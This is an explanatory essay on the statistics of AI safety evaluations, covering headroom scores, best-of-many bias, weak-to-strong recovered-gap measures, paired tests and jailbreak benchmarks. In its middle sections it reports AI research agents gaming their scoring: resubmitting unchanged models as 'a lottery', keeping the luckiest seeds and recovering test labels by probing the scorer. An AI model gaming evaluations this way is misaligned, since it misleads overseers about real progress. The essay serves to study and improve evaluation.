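The geometric mean of k shares is the k-th root of their product. Chen and colleagues chose it because it rewards methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0. They also give 0 to any method that falls below the baseline on any benchmark.

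The drawback of the geometric mean is that it is very sensitive to the weakest benchmark result, including any noise in it. Suppose a method closes 90%, 80% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, for a geometric mean of 19%. If the last figure rises to 5%, the geometric mean rises to 33%. With 100 baseline failures on that benchmark, four more right answers would produce the entire increase.

This seems to have happened with sycophancy, the lowest result in the table. The winning method closed 68% of the headroom on a benchmark that tests feedback on users' work and 33% on one that tests judgements of personal conflicts. The geometric mean of all three benchmarks is 26%, so the method must have closed only about 8% on the third. With 200 items and a baseline of 50%, that share has a standard error of about 10 points, so the result on that benchmark alone is not enough to tell whether the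 method helped there. With slightly worse luck, the overall score would have been 0.

In two further runs on larger models, agents worked on ten behaviours at once, and Petri supplied the scores. A single behaviour that did not improve would have reduced the plain geometric mean to 0, so Chen and colleagues instead took the geometric mean across the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share of behaviours that improved.

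The new formula can score a method higher for making a model slightly worse on one behaviour than for making it slightly better. Suppose a method closes 50% of the headroom on nine behaviours and makes the tenth worse by 0.1%. Its score is 0.9 × 50%, or 45%. If the tenth behaviour improves by 0.1% instead, it is included in the geometric mean, and the score falls 18 points to 27%. The published winners improved the model on all ten behaviours, so they didn't benefit from this flaw, but the winners of a different search might.

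### The best of 150 methods

When researchers try many methods and report the one that scored highest, the reported score is usually too high, an effect called best-of-many bias. The winner is likely to be a good method that also had good luck, and the luck won't repeat.

The highest score among many methods can overstate how much of the gap the winner closes. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each truly closes half the headroom on three benchmarks of 200 items, with a baseline of 50%. Each method then fails on 25% of items, and the standard error of the share it closes on one benchmark is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) / 0.5, or 6.1 points. (The baseline's error doesn't matter here, since all the methods share it.) Averaging the three benchmarks reduces this to 3.5 points. The highest of 150 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.65 standard errors above the mean, so the winner would score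 about 59%, although every method truly closes only 50%.

The bias is smaller when the methods' true shares differ. If those shares have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 28 points above the average method, and only about 3 of those points will be due to luck. The agents' methods varied widely and improved over time, so luck probably explains only a small part of results such as 82%. Luck could matter much more when choosing between methods with similar scores near the top of the leaderboard.

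Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Some agents also tried to exploit this bias. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Under the assumptions above, the best of ten such resubmissions would gain about 5 points on average.

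Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, and Chen and colleagues didn't report any flagged method as a winner. But removing exact reruns doesn't remove the bias. An agent that slightly changes a training setting and resubmits is doing legitimate research, yet it also gets another chance to get a high score by luck.

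Repeating the whole search does little to reduce the bias either. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception headroom on average across several runs, compared with 82% in the run shown in the table. This is good evidence that the agents can reach such scores reliably. But each run contributes the score of its best method, and an average of best scores is still biased upwards. To remove the bias, researchers need to test the chosen method again on new items.

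### What the held-out benchmarks and audits add

For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which had played no part in choosing it. If the methods had no effect, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The improvements are therefore real, but this result shows little about their size. A method that closed 82% of the gap on the original benchmarks could close 20% on the held-out one and still count as a success.

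It also matters how much the held-out test differs from the one the agents optimised against. For power seeking, the held-out items are unseen games from the same benchmark, while for deception they come from a separate one.

One of the study's experiments suggests that testing on a single held-out benchmark can miss a serious weakness. A team of agents optimised only one prompt injection benchmark, and its winning method closed 71% of the headroom there. The method closed −12% and 2% on two other benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues concluded that it didn't generalise. However, their chart shows that it closed 69% on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark they used for prompt injection in the main study, so they would have missed the failure if they had tested only on that benchmark.

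For the Petri audits and the tests on larger models, Chen and colleagues chose whichever of the leading methods for each behaviour had the best held-out score. As they point out, this made the held-out benchmark part of the selection, so Petri was the independent test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

Petri also gives some idea of how much of the gain carries over. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 conversations each:

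| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The safest score is 1, so the winner for prompt injection closed (8.7 − 2.1) / (8.7 − 1), or 86%, of the distance to it, similar to its 79% on the benchmarks. The same calculation for deception gives only 28%, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. Petri's judge rates the worst moment in a conversation, so the two scales measure different things, but a reader who saw only the 82% would expect a much more honest model.

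The winner for deception was also no safer than the middling method. It scored 0.2 points worse, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 better to 1.1 worse. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations: there may be a limit to what can be learned from the benchmarks, the small models may already be nearly as safe as they can get, or progress may continue too slowly for this test to detect. The same pattern would also appear if the winning methods had ranked first by luck. Four methods for each of two behaviours aren't enough to distinguish between these four explanations.

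The method that ranked near the bottom for deception closed a little of the gap on the benchmarks, but the model trained with it scored significantly worse on Petri than the untrained model. A small positive share is therefore not evidence that a model has become safer.

Petri isn't an independent check when agents optimise for its score. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. The best of about 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, and the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic describes this as nearly matching its production models. The agent left 35% of the gap open and Anthropic's own training left 28%, so the agent's version had a quarter more left to fix.

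### Comparing agents with human researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The team implemented each idea, trained the model with three random seeds and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. For each of the seven behaviours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

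Anthropic's summary states the result for deception in two ways that leave very different impressions. Its chart compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the humans, but the 85% is an average of winning methods, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The text instead compares the best from each side, and reports that Claude's method performed "20% better" than the top human proposal. Claude's method scored 82% and the human proposal 68%, a lead of 14 percentage points.

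On sycophancy the agents also led by 14 points, closing 26% of the gap against 12% for the best human idea. Calculated the same way, that is 117% better. The ratio is larger only because both shares are smaller. If we compare the shares of the gap left open instead, the agents' relative lead is larger on deception. There they left 18% and the best human idea left 32%, which is 44% less. On sycophancy they left 74% against 88%, which is 16% less.

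Best-of-many bias favours the agents, which had about 150 attempts at each behaviour, while the humans had between one and seven. This could account for several of the 14 points, but not for the jailbreak result, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%.

A more important difference is that the agents saw their scores and could revise their methods, while the humans submitted an idea and never learned how it scored. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9), but five agents worked at once, so this is up to 32 hours of work in total.

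### A capability check that a 13-point loss can pass

Safety training can make a model less useful, so the study disqualified methods that damaged general ability. It measured general ability with 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 prompts from IFEval (following instructions). It disqualified a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on at least one of these tests was entirely below the untrained model's.

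Suppose the untrained model gets 140 of 200 right, or 70%. Its interval extends 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 6.4 points, on either side. If the trained model gets 114 right, or 57%, its interval extends 6.9 points on either side. The top of the trained model's interval is 63.9% and the bottom of the untrained model's is 63.6%, so the two overlap and the method passes despite a loss of 13 points.

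Requiring the intervals to separate is stricter than an ordinary significance test. The standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors, so an ordinary test would flag a loss of a little over 9 points. Under the study's rule, a method with a true loss of 10 points would pass about three-quarters of the time.

IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. Ten falls out of ten are hard to attribute to chance, even though several behaviours shared a model and therefore a baseline. The winner for reward hacking also lost 10 points on GSM8K. All of these drops passed the test that was used, although an ordinary test would probably have flagged most of them. MMLU scores, in contrast, were flat or higher for eight of the ten methods.

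Chen and colleagues report these losses and write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". But the first version of their paper summarised the result as "preserving general capability". The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says "largely preserving", which is more accurate. Anthropic's summary still says the fixes worked without degrading capabilities.

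The check is flawed because it treats a failure to detect harm as evidence that there is none. A smaller test makes the check easier to pass. With 50 questions instead of 200, a loss of 26 points would pass.

Medical researchers who want to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one use a non-inferiority test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. They first fix a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference is better than that margin, so a small, noisy study makes passing harder.

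With a margin of 5 points, 200 questions are too few. Even if the trained and untrained models both scored exactly 70%, the interval for the difference would run from −9 to +9 points, and the method would fail. The interval would fit inside the margin with about 650 questions, but a harmless method would need about 1,300 to have an 80% chance of passing. Choosing the margin is a judgement about how much usefulness to give up for a safety gain. Researchers should choose it before they see the results, and report what they chose.

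The study ran its check on every submission, using 300 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions, so each run had to finish within minutes. A proper non-inferiority test may be too slow to run that often, but researchers could keep the quick check during the search and run the full test only on the winner.

Searching many methods also makes a lenient check more lenient, because methods that gain safety by becoming less useful will tend to land just inside the limit. In the two runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues added a check for refusing harmless requests, on a scale from 1 to 10. On the smaller of the two models, the untrained model scored 1.011, with an interval reaching up to 1.024. The winning method scored 1.047 and only just passed, because its interval reached down to 1.024. It probably refuses slightly more often than the untrained model. The highest-scoring submission in that run closed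 48% of the gap, more than twice the winner's 22%, but failed the check because it refused too much.

### Performance gap recovered in the April study

Headroom closed measures progress towards a perfect score, which may be out of reach. An earlier Anthropic study, published in April, measured progress towards the score of a better-trained model instead.

It concerns weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem of humans overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues introduced the experiment in 2023. As EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains it, researchers first train a small "weak supervisor" on a task and have it label new examples. They train a larger "strong student" on those imperfect labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on the correct labels, to serve as a "strong ceiling". If W, S and C are the scores of the weak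 supervisor, the student and the ceiling, then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

This is the performance gap recovered.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

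The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose methods. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out the correct labels for individual test items by changing one answer at a time and checking how the PGR changed. Anthropic says it disqualified the hacks it found, but 0.97 is still the highest of many scores on one test set.

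Later tests gave lower and more varied results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they didn't extract the strong model's preferences well enough, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment.

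The 0.5 points can't be compared with 0.97, because nobody has published the gap for the production test. The method recovered 5% of the gap if it was 10 points, but half of it if it was 1 point. A result "within the noise" also doesn't mean that the method failed. At an accuracy of around 70%, two independent tests would need about 65,000 items each to measure a difference to within half a point.

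### The standard error of a recovered gap

All three scores in the PGR formula are uncertain. We can find the combined effect of these uncertainties by calculating how much the PGR changes when each score changes slightly. Let G = C − W be the gap.

- If the student's score rises by one point, the PGR rises by 1/G.
- If the ceiling rises by one point, the PGR falls by PGR/G, because the same gain is now a smaller share of a larger gap.
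- If the weak supervisor's score rises by one point, the PGR falls by (1 − PGR)/G, because both the gain and the gap shrink.

Multiplying each effect by the standard error of its score, then squaring and adding, gives

SE(PGR) = (1/G) × √(SE_S² + PGR² × SE_C² + (1 − PGR)² × SE_W²).

This assumes the three errors are independent. The student's error always counts in full. The ceiling's error matters most when the PGR is near 1, and the weak supervisor's error matters most when the PGR is near 0.

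Suppose each model answers 1,000 items, and the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 65% and the ceiling 70%. The PGR is 0.5. The scores have standard errors of 1.55, 1.51 and 1.45 points, so the formula gives the PGR a standard error of 1.84 / 10, or 0.18. The 95% interval is 0.5 ± 0.36, or 0.14 to 0.86. If the weak supervisor instead scores 50% and the ceiling 80%, the gap is 30 points and the interval is 0.5 ± 0.12. Tripling the gap makes the estimate three times as precise, which would otherwise take nine times as many items.

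Suppose the gap is 20 points, from 60% to 80%, again with 1,000 items. A PGR of 0.97, which is near the ceiling, would then have an interval of about ±0.17. The student might have recovered only four fifths of the gap or done slightly better than the ceiling.

Researchers sometimes include only the student's error when they calculate the error in the PGR. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. With a ceiling of 0.898, these figures imply a gap of about 0.21 between the weak supervisor and the ceiling. Dividing 0.009 by that gap gives the published error of 0.042, which therefore leaves out any error in the ceiling and the weak supervisor. If each of them also had an error of 0.009, the error in the PGR would be 0.052, nearly a quarter larger.

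The formula is accurate only for small errors, so it is unreliable when the gap is not much larger than its own standard error. Fieller's method is safer in that case. If the three standard errors reflect only the number of test items, the formula also leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be considerable for small models.

### Values outside 0 to 1, and how to average them

As *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) points out, the student usually scores between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR usually lies between 0 and 1. It is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, as happened with the agents' second-best method on coding, and exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling.

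That can happen by chance, but it can also be real, because the ceiling is the score of one training method. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 trained copies of the strong model, which usually improves accuracy. If the ceiling came from a single copy, some of the recovered gap came from combining copies, not from learning from a weak supervisor.

When the gap is close to zero, the PGR can take almost any value. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reports an extreme case. The researchers used language models trained to answer truthfully when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob", and tested whether simple classifiers could read the true answer from a model's internal activity even in Bob's prompts. They measured accuracy with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect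 classification. On a dataset about authors, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64 after rounding, and the PGR ranged from −23.80 to 5.38 depending on the classifier, which makes it useless for judging the classifiers on that dataset.

A few such values can distort an average. The classifier CCS has a mean PGR of −1.46 across the 11 datasets, which suggests that it greatly widened the gap. Yet its PGR was between 0.28 and 0.93 on nine of them. The researchers avoided the problem by averaging the scores before dividing, which gives a PGR of 0.54.

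An average of ratios gives every dataset the same weight, however small its gap. A ratio of averages weights each dataset by the size of its gap, so a dataset with a gap of 30 points counts 30 times as much as one with a gap of 1 point. The ratio of averages is far more stable, but it can hide a failure on a dataset with a small gap. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong* averages ratios across several weak supervisors, which is reasonable as long as they all score well below the ceiling.

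The choice of averaging method matters much less when no gap is small. In the August run on the smaller of the two larger models, the winning method's shares for the ten behaviours ranged from 9% to 54%. Their ordinary average is 25.5%, and their geometric mean is 21.6%. The average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92, and calculating the share from those averages gives 24.6%.

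## Testing the same prompts twice: the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Most of the intervals so far treat the two rates in a comparison as independent. AI evaluators can often do better, because they can give a model the same prompts in both conditions. Vaccine researchers can't do this in a trial, since each person gets either the vaccine or the placebo.

The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared AI tests, uses such a paired design. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and then versions of the same requests altered by jailbreak techniques. An automated grader judged every response. The published results cover 11 techniques.

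The benchmark uses three measures:

- The baseline unsafe-response rate is the number of unsafe responses to the unmodified prompts, divided by the number of graded responses to them.
- The attack success rate is the same fraction for the altered prompts.
- The Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses at baseline minus the share of safe responses under attack.

The gap therefore equals the attack success rate minus the baseline rate, in percentage points. The baseline matters because an attack success rate also counts prompts on which the model would have failed without any attack.

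| Hazard | Baseline | Under attack | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.2 | 4.9 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.6 | 0.9 |
| All 11 hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.6 | 1.7 |

The paper's summary gives the overall gap of 7.57 percentage points as "7.57%", which a reader could mistake for a relative change. In relative terms, unsafe responses rose by 68% and safe ones fell by 8.5%.

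The ratio of 10.7 for violent crimes is very uncertain. Eight models answering 24 prompts produce only 192 baseline responses, so the baseline rate of 1.56% represents three unsafe responses. With two, the ratio would have been 16, and with four it would have been 8. The exact interval for 3 in 192 runs from 0.3% to 4.5%, so chance error in the baseline alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 4 and 50. Over the same interval, the gap varies only between 12 and 16 percentage points, which is a good reason to report the gap instead.

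Maple and colleagues caution that hazards with a high baseline have less room to get worse. That limit explains little of the pattern, because sexual content still had 80 points of room, compared with 98 for violent crimes.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than at baseline. The results don't show whether these models recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, or whether the grader misread their answers.

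### No margins of error

Maple and colleagues publish no margins of error, explaining that these would cover only sampling error and leave out the grader's mistakes. In validation, the grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses. That rate can't hold across the benchmark, where it flagged only 18.65% of all responses under attack. The researchers also point out that 24 prompts per hazard is a small sample, so they withhold each model's results for individual hazards until they can report margins of error with them.

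That rule is sensible, but they do publish each model's overall gap, and even a partial interval for it would help. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, has a gap of 3.3 points. If its baseline rate is close to the average, the standard error of that rate over 264 prompts is 1.9 points, and a 95% interval extends 3.8 points on either side. The gap could then be due to chance in the baseline, unless the pairing removes much of the error.

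The benchmark's grades have the same problem because they depend on the ratio of a model's unsafe-response rate to a reference model's. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". Suppose a model fails on 79 of the 264 prompts and the reference fails on 53. The ratio is 1.49, but its unpaired confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 2.0, so the true grade could be "Good" or "Fair".

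### Counting the prompts that changed

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 prompts, applies a fix and runs the same prompts again. Failures fall from 40 to 20, a relative drop of 50%. Because the prompts are the same, the developer can also count how many changed in each direction:

| | Passes after | Fails after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| Failed before | 25 | 15 | 40 |
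| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The fix repaired 25 prompts, 5 are newly broken, and the other 170 gave the same result both times.

McNemar's test uses only the 30 prompts whose results changed. If the fix made no difference overall, each result would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test gives the probability that 30 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 5. The probability of five or fewer heads is 174,437 / 2³⁰, and doubling it to include five or fewer tails gives P = 0.0003.

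An unpaired test compares 40 in 200 with 20 in 200 as if the developer had used two separate sets of prompts. The average failure rate is 15%, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or 3.6 points. The 10-point difference is 2.8 standard errors, which gives P = 0.005. This is about 16 times the paired P value, because two separate sets of prompts could differ in difficulty by chance.

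The fix may not have caused the 5 new failures. A model that sometimes fails on a prompt can pass it in one run and fail it in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. McNemar's test allows for this because such switches are equally likely in both directions, provided the developer didn't use the first run to choose the prompts.

The exact test is more cautious than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate should be close to 5%, but it averaged 2% and never exceeded 3.7%. They prefer the mid-P version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from P. In the example this lowers P from 0.0003 to 0.0002, which doesn't change the conclusion. In one of their medical examples, with 21 children, it lowers P from 0.070 to 0.039, below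 the usual 0.05 threshold.

OpenAI used the exact version of the test in its GPT-5.5 Instant card. This version is more cautious than the mid-P version, which does little harm when a developer wants to claim an improvement. But it is also more likely to miss that an update has made a model worse, so the mid-P version is better for detecting regressions.

### The paired interval for a relative drop

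A P value doesn't show how large the drop is. For that the developer needs an interval, and the log-ratio method from the vaccine trial works here with a different standard error. Let x₀ and x₁ be the numbers of failures before and after the fix, b the number of prompts it repaired, and c the number newly broken. Then

SE = √((b + c) / (x₀ × x₁)) = √(30 / (40 × 20)) = 0.194.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 and undoing the logarithm gives a factor of 1.46. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 0.5 by this factor gives 0.34 and 0.73, so the 95% interval for the relative drop is 27% to 66%. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 0.255 and an interval of 18% to 70%. An unpaired test would need about 350 prompts in each condition to match the precision of the paired test with 200.

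The reason for the gain is clearer if we write the same formula in terms of d, the number of prompts that failed both times:

SE = √(1/x₁ + 1/x₀ − 2d / (x₀ × x₁)).

The more failures the two runs share, the smaller the standard error. If failures before and after were unrelated, 20% of the 200 prompts would fail before and 10% of those would fail after, so 4 prompts would fail both times. Setting d to 4 gives exactly the unpaired standard error. The example has 15 shared failures because some prompts are harder than others, and the formula removes the error this causes. If the runs share fewer failures than chance predicts, which is unusual, the paired interval is wider and the unpaired interval is too narrow.

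Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the two failure rates and the number of prompts, because these don't determine how many prompts failed both times. Medical papers often omit the paired interval or get it wrong. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) examined 20 studies described as matched one to one and found that only 9 correctly calculated and reported an interval.

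They also show how to recover the missing table from a P value. In one study of 60 matched pairs of patients with severe sepsis, 70% of those who also had a fungal infection died, compared with 50% of those who didn't. McNemar's test gave P = 0.023, which corresponds to 2.27 standard errors. The large-sample version of the test calculates this as (b − c) / √(b + c). There were 42 deaths in one group and 30 in the other, so b − c is 12. That makes b + c 28, and the two counts 20 and 8. The ratio of death rates is then 0.71, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.95. AI developers who publish two rates, the number of prompts and a precise McNemar P value therefore give readers enough to calculate the interval, even without the table.

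The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is less accurate when failures are rare. Bonett and Price (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data*, combine two Wilson intervals instead and report that this works at least as well as an earlier method.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap avoids the need for a formula. It estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the data. For a relative drop on paired prompts, the steps are:

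1. Make a table with one row per prompt, containing its result before the fix and its result after.
2. Draw 200 rows at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Count the failures before and after in the drawn rows, and calculate the relative drop.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

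In the example, the interval is about 29% to 68%, close to the formula's 27% to 66%. Keeping each prompt's two results in one row preserves the overlap between the runs. If the developer redrew the two columns separately, the interval would be about as wide as the unpaired one. Redrawing separately is right when the groups contain different people. *Distribution of postpartum blood loss* does this with its treatment groups to get an interval for a relative risk.

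The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few failures. Suppose only 10 of the 200 prompts failed before the fix, 1 of those still fails, and no others have started failing. The relative drop is 90%, and the bootstrap interval runs from 67% to 100%. An exact binomial interval for 1 remaining failure out of 10 gives 55% to 99.7%, even though it assumes the fix can't break anything. The paired formula gives 36% to 98%. The bootstrap's lower limit is too high because redrawing can only repeat the one remaining failure in the sample.

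The upper limit of 100% is also an artefact. About 37% of the redrawn samples do not include the one remaining failure, so they show a drop of 100%. Whenever three or fewer failures remain among 200 prompts, more than 2.5% of the samples contain none of them, and the interval reaches 100%. If no failures remain, every sample shows a drop of 100%, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

When baseline failures are rare, some samples may contain none, which makes the ratio's denominator zero. With 3 baseline failures in 200 prompts, this happens in about 5% of the samples. A program that discards these samples without warning makes the fix look better, because it removes the cases in which the baseline failure rate was lowest.

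The bootstrap interval is also too narrow when there are very few prompts. With 10 prompts, the bootstrap's standard error is about 5% too small even for a simple average, and its percentile interval isn't widened to account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only 10 results.

The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, uses the same redrawn samples but chooses different percentiles. It makes two adjustments:

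- If more than half of the redrawn ratios fall on one side of the original ratio, BCa shifts both percentiles to compensate.
- BCa estimates how quickly the standard error grows as the ratio grows, by leaving out one prompt at a time and recalculating. It then moves further out on the side where errors are larger.

When failures fall from 40 to 20, BCa moves the limits by only about a percentage point. When they fall from 10 to 1, it lowers the lower limit from 67% to about 50%, which is much more realistic. But the upper limit stays at 100%, because BCa can't add failures that are missing from the redrawn samples. An exact method is safer with so few failures.

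### Ten responses to one prompt

The calculations so far assume one response per prompt in each condition. Evaluators often collect several because a model's answers vary. Ten responses to one prompt are not independent tests, since a prompt that gets one bad answer is likely to get another. Statisticians call a group of related results like this a cluster.

Suppose a developer collects ten responses to each of 20 prompts, and 40 of the 200 responses are failures. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.8 points. But if all 40 failures came from 4 prompts that fail every time, the developer has learned only that 4 of 20 prompts fail. The standard error is then √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or 8.9 points.

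Miller brought the standard remedy from the social sciences to model tests in 2024. Let s be the score of one response, s̄ the average score and n the total number of responses. The clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of [sum of (s − s̄) within the cluster]²).

If the responses to a prompt tend to be above or below average together, their deviations add up before they are squared, and the clustered standard error grows. It stays close to the usual standard error if the responses are unrelated, because their deviations mostly cancel. The threefold difference Miller found on one reading test was the largest of three. The clustered standard error was 1.1 times the usual one on another reading test and 1.9 times on a mathematics test that asks each question in several languages.

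To compare two models on the same questions, Miller replaces each score with the difference d between the models' scores. Without clusters, the paired standard error is

SE = √(sum of (d − d̄)² / (n(n − 1))).

In the example with 200 prompts, d is 1 for the 25 repaired prompts, −1 for the 5 newly broken ones and 0 for the rest. The standard error of the 10-point difference is 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 if we ignore the pairing. When the prompts are clustered, Miller replaces s with d in the clustered formula.

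These formulas apply to absolute differences. For ratios, *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) adapts several standard intervals by replacing the number of responses with an effective sample size. This is the number of independent responses that would carry as much information. For n responses, with m per prompt and a correlation of r between them, a common estimate is n / (1 + (m − 1)r). With 200 responses in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / 5.5, or about 36. If failures fell from 40 to 20 between two such runs, the unpaired interval for the relative drop would run from −61% to 85% instead of from 18% to 70%.

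Extra responses to the same prompts help, but less than extra prompts. Miller gives an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Under the same assumption, 200 questions answered once give half the standard error of 20 questions answered ten times.

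The MLCommons benchmark has a similar structure. Eight models and 11 techniques can produce up to 2,112 attacked responses from the 24 prompts for one hazard. The 95% interval for violent crimes would extend only 1.6 points either side of 16.67% if those responses were independent, but 15 points if all responses to the same prompt agreed. The actual margin is between these two figures, and only the unpublished results for each prompt could narrow it down.

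To bootstrap clustered data, the developer redraws whole prompts, each with all its responses from both conditions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free Python library released in July, provides this, along with McNemar's test and both kinds of bootstrap. It takes a table of results for each item, and Chandrahas says none of the methods are new. It has two limitations for someone reporting a relative drop. Its paired comparison gives an interval for the difference but not for the ratio, which the user must calculate separately. It also uses the exact McNemar test when fewer than 25 items changed and a continuity-corrected version otherwise, and Fagerland and colleagues recommend against both.

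Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on the general knowledge test MMLU. After a correction for 36 comparisons, 3 of the 8 gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests because only the total scores were public. Paired tests, which need results for each question, would probably have been more sensitive, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

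### When two success rates measure different things

A narrow interval is useful only if the two rates measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not meet this requirement.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers must specify which harmful requests they care about, what counts as a harmful response, what the attacker may do, and how to combine several attempts into one result. They consider a comparison of two success rates meaningful if the two probabilities are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its own probability.

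Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of failing the first condition is a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the method with the 31% rate, the researchers judged one response per prompt. For the other, they collected 392 responses per prompt and judged only the one that a scoring model rated most promising. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent responses would be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new medical treatment by survival after two years and the old one by survival after three.

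The same mistake can produce a relative drop when nothing has improved. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to each prompt 5% of the time, both before and after a fix. The developer tests the old version with ten attempts per prompt, counts a prompt as a failure if any response is harmful, and gets a failure rate of 40%. Testing the new version with one attempt per prompt gives 5%, an apparent relative drop of 87.5%. With 2,000 prompts in each test, the unpaired 95% interval for the drop runs from 85% to 90%, and more prompts would narrow it further. The interval correctly describes the chance error in both rates, but the difference between them comes entirely from the number of attempts.

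Even with equal numbers of attempts, the relative drop depends on what that number is. Suppose a fix really does cut the chance of a harmful response from 5% to 1% on every prompt:

| Attempts per prompt | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 80% |
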